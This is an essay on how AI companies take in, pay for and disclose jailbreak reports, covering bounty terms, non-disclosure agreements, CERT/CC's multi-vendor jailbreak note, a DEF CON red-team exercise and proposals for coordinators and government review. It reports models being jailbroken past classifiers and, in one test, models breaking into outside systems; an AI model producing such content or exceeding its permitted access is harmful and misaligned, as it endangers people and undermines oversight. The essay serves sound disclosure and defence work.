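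The point about the user's own session makes sense for a company that ranks flaws by the harm they do to its customers, since someone who talks a chatbot into swearing has not touched anyone else's account. It makes much less sense when the chatbot gives instructions for a weapon. Duplicates are a real difficulty, but they are mainly a reason not to pay for every report, and Google could still accept reports without paying. The claim about infinite jailbreaks is the most serious of the three, but a company can make a system safer without making it perfect, and software companies keep fixing flaws even though they don't expect to find them all.

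Brown and Jaycox acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and that researchers kept asking Google to include them. They wrote that the company planned to fund selected researchers to study how to classify jailbreaks and recognise duplicates.

Google kept the exclusion when it opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that such a programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google offered up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of its main products, and up to $30,000 for an outstanding report, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Prompt injection was also out of scope, but the programme covered attacks that leak a user's sensitive data without approval, so Google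 would presumably still pay for a planted instruction that did this. Google seems to care more about what an attack does to its users than about how the attack works.

Google's other stated reason is that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, saying defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims could be true, since a company might block each known class quickly and still need years to make new classes rare.

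Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback functions in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of them. One was the thumbs-down button, which let users label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe" but gave no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. The other was a form for reporting illegal content, which carried a warning that filing it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Neither had a place to describe the jailbreak method rather than the answer it produced.

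This kind of feedback probably works well enough for common, minor failures, because a company can collect thousands of bad answers and use them in training. It is a poor way to report a universal jailbreak, because engineers need to know the technique and that one report may matter more than all the others that week. Google puts few restrictions on researchers. Brown and Jaycox ask for reasonable notice before publication, but they say "we buy bugs, not silence" and that Google does not try to control what people disclose.

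In April 2026, Meta similarly used its bug bounty page to ask for reports of privacy and security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data, and directed other feedback elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave count Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks. In its safety report on the Muse Spark model, Meta acknowledged that, "like many peer models", the model was susceptible when working as an agent to jailbreaks that adapt to its defences. Meta called this an active area of research across the industry.

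Under the reporting rules that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had in force in February 2026, jailbreaks go to the safety team by email, while flaws in its products go to a HackerOne programme that pays up to $20,000. The company promises in *Trust & Safety* to take every report seriously. Barton-Cooper says that when he emailed the safety team about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, he received only an automated reply.

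These companies are typical. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) surveyed 264 AI vendors and found that jailbreaks were among the issues they most often ruled out of scope. OpenAI used to give much the same reason as Google. In 2024 it told researchers that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and directed them to a separate form so that its own researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

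In March OpenAI (2026) widened what it pays for by opening a public Safety Bug Bounty, mainly for problems with agents, such as planted text that hijacks a customer's assistant. An attack must work at least half the time to qualify, which avoids the reproducibility problem that Google had. OpenAI still excludes ordinary jailbreaks, and gives the example of one that produces rude language or facts that anyone could find with a search engine. It may pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a "discrete" remedy.

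Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty, along with harmful content and false answers. Under its May 2026 terms, it asks people to report them by email instead, with enough detail to reproduce the problem.

### Biological jailbreaks as confidential paid findings

OpenAI and Anthropic single out universal jailbreaks that make a model help with biological weapons, and each company runs a private bounty for them.

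Such payments are recent. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. Anthropic was starting to offer up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk fields, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Participants tested a safety system that Anthropic had not yet released.

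Anthropic's maximum reward is now $35,000, under the terms in force in May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, anyone can apply at any time, and the company invites those it accepts through HackerOne. It gives them free access to a version of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect the public one, and a set of harmful biological questions. A jailbreak qualifies if it is new, gets past the classifiers and produces detailed answers to a wide range of the questions. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are, and makes the final decision.

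OpenAI set a stricter test in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which asked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of its biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. OpenAI invited trusted specialists and also considered applications.

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000. Applicants need a ChatGPT account and give their name, affiliation and experience. Since late July the programme has covered GPT-5.6 instead of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says it will tell participants when the scope changes again. The permanent programme is an improvement for researchers, because OpenAI accepted applications for its 2025 bounty for only three weeks.

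A fixed list of questions avoids much of the trouble that Google described. The company does not have to guess whether a jailbreak is serious, because it chose questions whose answers would be dangerous. It also has fewer duplicates to sort out, since few techniques will answer every question. But many serious findings do not fit the list. A narrow jailbreak that reveals one crucial step towards a weapon might earn a partial award or nothing.

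OpenAI and Anthropic now describe their bounties as biological, which leaves a surprising gap for chemical weapons. OpenAI's 2025 bounty had ten biological and chemical questions, and Anthropic's 2024 offer covered chemical weapons by name. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the bounties programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is broader than the published terms. Someone who found a jailbreak that worked only for nerve agents would apparently have to use a general reporting address and would not be paid under either bounty.

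### What participants may not say

Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's express permission to reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, other participants' names, or any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's April 2026 terms for GPT-5.5 applied the agreement to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and OpenAI still requires a non-disclosure agreement for its permanent programme.

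Neither company says when the restriction ends. But Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish what participants submit, with no further obligation to them. It can therefore describe a jailbreak in a research paper, while the person who found it needs permission to mention it.

Anthropic set very different rules for the Fable 5 cyber programme, which it opened after the shutdown. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak to it without signing an agreement. Researchers may publish once they coordinate the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing, so a researcher who needs the money still has a reason to accept the biological programme's stricter terms.

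Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because the government had just forced it to withdraw a model, and it badly needed to show that its process was credible. The timing supports this explanation, but the subject may also have made openness easier. Anthropic argues that responsible reporting of software flaws generally helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen in the same way. That is a good reason for more caution with biological answers, but it does not by itself explain why the two programmes should treat jailbreaks differently once Anthropic has fixed them.

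### The argument over indefinite secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main objection is that the agreements never expire. They argue that once a company has fixed a jailbreak, continued secrecy does more to protect its reputation than to protect the public. Governments and users cannot tell how often researchers defeat a model's safeguards or how quickly the provider responds.

They also point to jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. A participant who finds one in Anthropic's model may not know whether the agreement allows her to warn OpenAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which sets its general rules for security researchers, asks people who find a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each organisation separately. Under its public security bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports to other companies about similar flaws in their services.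 The terms of the biological bounty include no such promise, so a researcher has less freedom to warn other companies about a jailbreak for biological weapons than about an ordinary security flaw.

Strict terms may also drive good researchers away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". The article also cites readers of the technology forum Hacker News, most of whom criticised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One was interested in the work but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments are weak evidence of how many capable people stay away, and neither company publishes how many people apply. But people who refuse to sign can still publish, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers post their findings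 on X.

They go too far in saying that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a jailbreak for these weapons safely. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, and the company's public security bounty gives an email address for jailbreaks in general. On the page with the form, Anthropic does not offer payment or promise a reply. A researcher who refuses the agreement can still tell Anthropic, but has less assurance that anyone will act.

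Anthropic says only that its agreement protects the confidentiality of the programme. Providers could give better reasons for controlling disclosure. Fixes for jailbreaks are seldom complete, so someone who knew exactly how a technique worked could look for a variation that still succeeds. Also, if a company let participants publish as soon as it had fixed its own model, it could expose competitors whose models have the same weakness.

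Providers also have good reason to keep the questions secret. The questions show which biological knowledge a company considers most dangerous, and they would be hard to reuse once they were public. Participation is voluntary, and those who join get free access, the chance of a large payment and permission to run tests that would otherwise break the provider's usage rules.

These are strong reasons to keep the recipe secret, possibly for years, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not ask providers to release it. Under their proposal, the agreements could still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. The agreements would also make exceptions for telling governments and other affected companies. An attacker would gain very little from learning that someone had found a universal jailbreak in a particular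 model and that the company took six weeks to fix it. Anthropic itself described Amazon's finding in general terms and published how often its new classifier stopped the technique. The providers' reasons do not justify forbidding researchers to share the same kind of information about a biological jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in this debate. One of Barton-Cooper's reports went unanswered, and Gleave's organisation does the kind of testing they want providers to take more seriously. But their quotations from the agreements match the companies' terms, and the case for a time limit does not depend on their experience.

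Providers may also prefer not to know about their models' risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid recording these risks because the record could help someone sue it for negligence. They also argue that a company that grades its own jailbreaks has a reason to grade them leniently. These incentives don't prove that any particular company has suppressed a report, but they weaken the assumption that the party best able to fix a jailbreak will always want to.

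### When a provider finds someone else's flaw

OpenAI and Anthropic also find flaws in other companies' software, often using their own models, and then have to decide when to publish them. The rules they set for themselves in these cases are closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure.

Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI first reports a flaw privately to the vendor and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. But it reserves the right to publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor cannot be reached or is unlikely to act, if the two sides materially disagree about the flaw's severity, or if publication is essential to protect people. It can also inform national cybersecurity agencies and coordinators, either alongside the vendor or instead of it. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline and generally will not take part in other companies'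 bug bounties.

Anthropic aims to share details publicly 30 days after reporting a critical or high-severity flaw and 45 days after reporting any other, or after a patch, unless it has a compelling security reason not to follow this schedule.

Researchers in OpenAI's biological bounty are less free to disclose their findings than OpenAI is when it reports a flaw to a software vendor. If the vendor decided that the flaw wasn't dangerous, OpenAI could tell a coordinator or the public. A researcher in the bounty has promised to keep her findings confidential. If she reports a universal jailbreak and OpenAI decides that the answers are too vague to be dangerous, she can only argue with the people who rejected her report, unless OpenAI agrees to release her from that promise.

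Providers can fairly reply that the cases differ, because users have nothing to install when a provider fixes a jailbreak. That explains why software companies routinely disclose flaws and AI companies might not, but not why OpenAI should be free to bypass an unresponsive vendor while a researcher may not bypass OpenAI.

### Sharing between providers

Providers have a way to warn each other without telling the public. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an early statement of its policy, Anthropic argued that developers needed a process for disclosing significant risks and remedies to one another, and said it was trying one out with other AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. These include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to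 Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

The agreement could solve part of the problem with jailbreaks that work on several models. A bounty participant may be unable to warn a competitor, but Anthropic's terms let it share her submission. Anthropic could pass the technique to other members, who could test their own models and adjust their classifiers before the technique became public. Companies could also pool the examples they use to train those classifiers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want such sharing to be routine, and compare it to how makers of self-driving vehicles share crash data.

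However, outsiders cannot tell how much the members share. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to use the agreement heavily and publish figures on its use. A member that considers a jailbreak minor may see no reason to pass it on, even if the same technique does more damage on a competitor's model. Companies outside the forum would have to learn of the jailbreak some other way. Under Anthropic's cyber programme, the finder can write to those companies directly.

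## The view that a neutral coordinator should pass reports to everyone affected

A researcher who wants to warn every company affected by a jailbreak has to find the right address at each one, check whether it accepts such reports, and fill in its form. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Many researchers tell only one developer or nobody, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025).

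Supporters of a coordinator want the researcher to send one report to a neutral body, which would inform every affected company, set a deadline and arrange publication. They think this suits jailbreaks because the same technique often works on several companies' models. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who find a problem in one model are "not looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators". *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

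Supporters of this view also want a coordinator to have the report so that no provider can keep a finding secret indefinitely.

Without a coordinator, companies can disclose a shared problem at different times, as happened in a 2026 incident that did not involve a jailbreak. In late July, the testing firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests. Irregular considered the four cases a single issue, but the companies disclosed them separately over about seven weeks, with Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Anyone who read only the first announcement would have thought that only one company was affected.

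### A jailbreak that worked on eight services

CERT/CC has already coordinated at least one case of this kind. In April 2025 it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. The first jailbreak worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI, and the second worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost identical wording succeeded on each service, which CERT/CC took as evidence of a systemic weakness. It rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own but thought their reach increased the risk. It described both in general terms and did not print the prompts.

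CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, which it listed as Grok's vendor, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, giving the first five companies 50 days to respond and X 17 days.

DeepSeek is the only vendor with a statement in the note's records. It replied on 27 March that its model had made up the "system prompt" and "internal parameters" in the example it was sent, so no real information had leaked. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving the model's protection. Its entry reads "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak, although CERT/CC names DeepSeek among the affected services in the same note. The records list the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as unknown. Microsoft has no entry, even though both jailbreaks worked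 on Copilot.

CERT/CC nevertheless wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it did not name them. A business choosing between Claude and Gemini could not tell from the note whether Anthropic or Google had fixed anything.

The blank entries do not prove that six companies ignored CERT/CC. An earlier CERT/CC note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), describes a jailbreak of one OpenAI model. CERT/CC staff reproduced the jailbreak several times and found that ChatGPT would remove a prompt for breaking the rules and then answer it anyway. CERT/CC reported that OpenAI had mitigated the problem and quoted a spokesperson thanking the finder, but OpenAI's entry still records no vendor statement. Some of the six companies may have replied in a similarly informal way in April.

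CERT/CC seems to publish few notes about jailbreaks. Its *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists 15 notes from 25 September to 26 October 2026 and another 15 from 7 August to 16 September. None of the 30 titles mentions a jailbreak, though a few concern ordinary security flaws in AI software. Either few people send jailbreaks to CERT/CC or it declines most of those it receives.

### Who decides whether a report is valid

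The current proposals for a coordinator grew out of an earlier proposal about how to judge reports. If a software vendor rejects a report, the researcher can publish it and let other experts decide. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, 2024) thought this would work badly for AI models because often only the vendor has the data to show whether a report describes a real pattern or a few unlucky answers.

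Cattell and colleagues first widened what people could report beyond security weaknesses. They used the word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design, which can include biased output as well as jailbreaks. A developer would set out both in the model card, a document published with the model. The intent is what the model is for and how well it should perform. The scope covers its limits, including known problems that the developer does not expect to fix within a year.

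A single wrong answer would rarely count as a flaw, since everyone expects these models to make mistakes. The paper gives the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email doesn't help the vendor much, but a report of an easy way to get emails past it does.

Under Cattell and colleagues' process, the researcher submits the inputs and outputs and explains how they violate the model card. The vendor checks the evidence and can reject the report, for example because the samples are unrepresentative. The researcher can then appeal to a panel of independent experts, who may ask the vendor for confidential data and settle the dispute in private. Cattell and colleagues expected the panel's workload to be light because vendors and researchers would resolve most cases themselves. After a fix, the vendor could also rerun the samples on later versions to see whether the flaw had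 come back.

One difficulty is that the vendor writes the document the panel would use to judge it, so a company that promises little has few commitments to break. Cattell and colleagues noted that the card for one Mistral model was too sparse for their process. They suggested adding any widespread use of a model to its scope, even if the developer had not planned for it, which would partly solve this problem.

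They tested the idea in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, protected by a separate filter called WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 reports. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, but the paper describes only a panel from OLMo's own safety programme and volunteers who helped participants argue their cases. The event was therefore a better test of reporting than of independent judging.

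The panel asked whether each problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. It made the quickest checks first and sent most reports back at that stage. The most common fault was reporting another example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

Some participants found this frustrating, so during the first day the panel introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each. By the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, and participants had to demonstrate a more general failure to earn $500. One security engineer at first objected to both the original standard and the later change, but he learned to produce the stronger evidence and earned $2,350, nearly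 a third of the $7,400 the panel paid out from its $10,000 prize fund. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

The panel also found that the organisers had set up the WildGuard filter more permissively than expected. When it detected a harmful request, it sent OLMo an instruction to refuse instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal, so OLMo could still answer. Participants did not know this, and many of their reports reflected this setup as much as the model itself. An outside coordinator would have the same problem with a commercial product, because it usually cannot see which component failed.

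Deciding what was harmful also took judgement. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and others were illegal in one country and acceptable in another. The panel had to find out whether a chemical formula was dangerous, and consulted legal specialists on other reports. When a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, the panel added a warning against that use to the model card. The warning resolved the contradiction between the card and the model, but OLMo could still give the advice.

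McGregor and colleagues concluded that vendors should mainly reward reports of systematic failures and pay for single examples only within limits. They also recommended using reporters' track records to filter submissions and publishing successful reports as examples. The software logged every prompt and answer, which made it harder to present only the failures, but spot checks still found arguments that did not match the data. They wrote that the event would not have succeeded without staff who could talk to participants in person, which a coordinator receiving reports from strangers online could not do.

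### Getting one report to many companies

The appeal panel would settle a dispute between one researcher and one vendor, but would not warn other companies. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel addressed that problem by presenting a 34-author proposal for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass standardised reports to everyone a flaw affects.

British officials took a more cautious view that September. The National Cyber Security Centre worked with the AI Security Institute on the institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, about adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they welcomed new programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which they hoped would keep safeguards effective after release and encourage responsible disclosure. They advised developers to say clearly what counts as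 success, deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Professional Security adds that the advice drew on the institute's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

The officials also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that a developer needed good basic security before it opened a programme. They listed attacks that transfer between models as a subject for further research and asked whether companies could work together on them. The programmes they supported were run by individual developers, so they favoured public reporting but did not clearly favour a central coordinator.

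Longpre and several others then built a tool for distributing reports. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. They found that many researchers did not know the systems existed. Each system accepted different kinds of problem and classified them differently. The forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 at MITRE, the non-profit that manages the CVE list. Yet most lacked specific questions about details that engineers need, such as whether the reporter used a website or another company's product.

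Eight of the 12 systems had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared them with competitors. In the paper's comparison, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, had guidance for people whose reports involved child sexual abuse material. In many countries it is a crime to possess such images, even as evidence of a flaw.

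FLARE-AI is a free, open-source website that tries to solve these problems with a single form. The reporter starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the site blocks the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. Child-safety experts had worried that a reporting tool could end up distributing illegal images. The other two answers determine the type of report and which questions follow. For example, someone reporting a jailbreak sees questions about malicious use, while someone reporting accidental bad advice does not.

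The form has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. The reporter can remain anonymous. Optional questions bring the total to as many as 30, and include how to reproduce the flaw and whether the reporter plans to publish. Companies and coordinators said they needed to know about publication plans to decide what to handle first, but of the 12 existing reporting systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's included the question.

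The site then produces a file in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so that other organisations' software can read it. A coordinator's software can turn the file into a vulnerability report, while an incident database can take just the parts about harm. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, usually the named model's developer and relevant coordinators and databases. The reporter chooses which of these recipients get the file, or downloads it and sends it herself.

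This saves the reporter a lot of typing, but FLARE-AI does not test a jailbreak on other models. If she tested and named only Claude, someone would still have to work out that Gemini might be vulnerable. CERT/CC is supposed to help with this. Its experts and a specialist AI response team at the same institute receive the reports that reach VINCE, CERT/CC's case management system. If they think a report warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected companies and can issue a CVE number and a public note.

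When the demo opened on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu and colleagues. For everyone else, it generated the file and a list of recipients, and the reporter had to send the file. Carnegie Mellon University describes VINCE as one of the channels to which FLARE-AI connects, but McIlvenny uses the future tense to describe what the integration makes possible. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

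### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 plan deals specifically with jailbreaks and combines independent judging with shared reporting. They want a new organisation in the medium term and four immediate changes from individual providers. These include narrower non-disclosure agreements, regular sharing of jailbreak data between companies, and a year-round reporting channel that covers cyberattacks as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

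The last is a public severity scale, detailed enough for a specialist to tell whether a jailbreak meets the standard. If a provider grades its own reports, researchers should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert. The provider could overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include the case in published statistics. The expert would have less power than Cattell and colleagues' panel, so companies may find this arrangement easier to accept.

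Gleave's own experience helps explain why he and Barton-Cooper want outside judges. They write that developers know his organisation, FAR.AI, and listen to its findings, but dispute how severe the findings are, decide on their own when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. Developers are unlikely to treat a researcher they don't know any better.

The new organisation, which they call a clearinghouse, would have four functions:

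1. **Intake.** It would accept reports from users and researchers throughout the year, after checking their identity.
2. **Grading.** It would assess every report on one scale, developed with the leading companies, and ask outside specialists to check answers that appeared dangerous.
3. **Coordination.** It would tell all affected providers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo, and help the companies share fixes.
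4. **Credit and publication.** It would help finders publish after the embargo, pay them from a fund supported by the providers, and release figures on the number of jailbreaks in each model, their severity and the time taken to fix them.

These functions would have fixed some of the problems in the April 2025 case. X would have heard about the jailbreaks on the same day as OpenAI instead of a month later, and the figures would have shown which companies took longest to respond. Payment could also attract people who would otherwise look for another buyer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

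One drawback of telling governments and providers at the same time is that officials would learn of each jailbreak before anyone had fixed it. US officials were in much the same position when they heard about Fable 5. The clearinghouse would at least give officials an independent grade for the finding, but it could not make them wait for the embargo to end.

### Secrecy, workload, money and power

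The clearinghouse would hold working methods for getting dangerous help from most of the leading models, including some that nobody had fixed. A thief who copied its files could use them against several companies at once. Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger, and FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports. But sending the full method to ten organisations still creates ten places from which someone could steal it. Longpre and colleagues propose giving full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases, which would reduce the number of sensitive copies.

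The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would have to store jailbreaks, since it would examine them for grading and might host examples for training classifiers. Storing them is not an entirely new kind of risk, because CERT/CC has held details of unpatched software flaws for decades. But fixes for jailbreaks are seldom complete, so the clearinghouse would need to restrict access to the full prompts even after the embargo.

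Its identity checks would help it enforce that embargo, but they might discourage people who fear that a provider will ban or sue them. FLARE-AI permits anonymous reports for this reason, even though anonymity makes it harder for recipients to ask questions or agree a publication date.

A successful coordinator would also attract many weak and repetitive reports, as happened with the $50 rewards at DEF CON. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports with small variations in the prompt could flood the system, and suggested using software to recognise similar reports. There could be many serious reports too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If one project can produce that many, a coordinator that promised to grade every report would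 probably fall behind quickly.

A neutral coordinator could cope better by accepting only the most dangerous findings. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives developers advance notice of a "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and those related to serious cyber or biological threats. It treats most other problems with a model's behaviour as a separate category. FLARE-AI accepts flaws of every kind, so the organisations that receive its reports have to do more of the sorting.

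The coordinator would also need money for staff. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that participating companies should fund the bounties, but they do not explain who would pay for specialists, testing and secure storage. If the companies paid for everything, they could threaten to withdraw when they disliked a grade. CERT/CC's notes carry the line "Sponsored by CISA", the US cybersecurity agency. That arrangement makes CERT/CC independent of the AI companies, but a Chinese provider, or an American one in a dispute with its own government, might not regard it as neutral. The coordinator would be safer with several funders whose interests differ.

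The most serious weakness is that providers can ignore a coordinator. Cattell and colleagues assumed that a ruling in the researcher's favour would start the vendor's repair process, but this works only if the vendor has agreed to accept such rulings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that FLARE-AI depends on companies choosing to engage, though they expect legal and regulatory pressure to encourage this. Mark Jaycox of Google co-wrote the FLARE-AI paper, yet Google still excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme, and a better reporting form will not change that. A provider's non-disclosure agreement may also prevent a researcher from sending the coordinator anything.

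A coordinator can publish its findings. Since a jailbreak seldom harms the chatbot's ordinary users, the pressure for a fix would have to come from business customers, journalists and regulators, who would need to know which companies had failed to act. The April 2025 note did not include that information. But CERT/CC did not need any company's permission to publish it, and none of the seven companies it had notified could keep the jailbreaks secret.

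## The view that government should assess reports and decide the response

A coordinator can tell the public that a company ignored a dangerous jailbreak, but it cannot order the company to change the model or take it offline. Governments sometimes can, as Anthropic learned in June 2026. Supporters of a government role want officials to assess how dangerous a reported jailbreak is and then decide what should happen to the model. The case for letting officials assess jailbreaks is much stronger than the case for letting them decide the response.

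### Why officials might judge better than companies

Some jailbreaks produce information about weapons or attacks on infrastructure, which are matters of national security. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, reported that its investigators had got past the safeguards on all four AI platforms they tested and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). The platforms were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). The test suggests that the weakness is common across the industry. It is weaker evidence of how much danger the plans added, since that depends on what the investigators could have found in a library or with a search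 engine.

Companies also have a commercial interest in playing down jailbreaks. A provider that rates a jailbreak as serious may have to withdraw a product or tighten a classifier so much that paying customers complain. Officials therefore had good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to retest the Amazon findings.

Officials may also know things that a company cannot. Suppose a jailbroken model explains one step in making a nerve agent. Someone has to judge whether the step would work and whether earlier groups failed at it. Many of the people who know this work for governments and can't discuss it with an AI company. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), already gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) a similar judgement to make about cyberattacks. The director uses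 a classified set of tests to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The argument from secret knowledge is most convincing for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In cybersecurity, much of the expertise is in private companies, and people outside government could judge the Fable 5 outputs quite well. But Cybersecurity Dive points out that the government has a unique understanding of what foreign hackers want and which industries criminal gangs are targeting. That knowledge could improve a company's assessment of a cyber jailbreak without replacing it.

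### The CNAS proposal

Two weeks after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, CNAS published a plan by Ben Hayum that would have the NSA and CAISI handle the next case.

The two agencies would meet model providers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead, because this can change quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on its defences without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a more powerful attack method in February, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The comparison is rough because the models came from different companies, but an official still relying on the January result in April would probably have been far too confident.

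The agencies would also run a permanent channel for reporting new jailbreaks. When a report came in, their staff would reproduce the attack, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. They would then grade its severity, share the result across government and authorise public disclosure in a way that kept the risk low.

Testing on several models would have been particularly useful in June. An agency that had Amazon's method and accounts with the main providers could probably have checked within days whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done.

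The response would depend on the grade. For a minor jailbreak, a provider might only have to patch it. For a more serious one, the provider might have to correct its safeguards more broadly, limit access to users who have verified their identity, or close the model to the public. Hayum adds that the government can also protect the likely targets. If a jailbreak let many more people attack computer systems, officials could help the owners secure those systems. This would reduce the damage even if nobody could fully fix the jailbreak, and the government is better placed to organise this help than any provider or coordinator.

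Hayum does not say how much time the agencies would have to grade a report, whether the provider would hear of the report first, or how it could dispute the grade. It is also unclear whether a researcher would need the agencies' permission to publish. An American law requiring such permission would very likely face a First Amendment challenge.

The NSA's part in the plan also creates a conflict of interest, because the agency gathers foreign intelligence and might prefer to keep a working jailbreak of a foreign model for its own use. *Policy Pulse* describes a similar problem with ordinary software flaws, which government hackers can exploit instead of getting them fixed. CAISI has no such conflict, which is a reason to put it in charge of intake and have the NSA advise.

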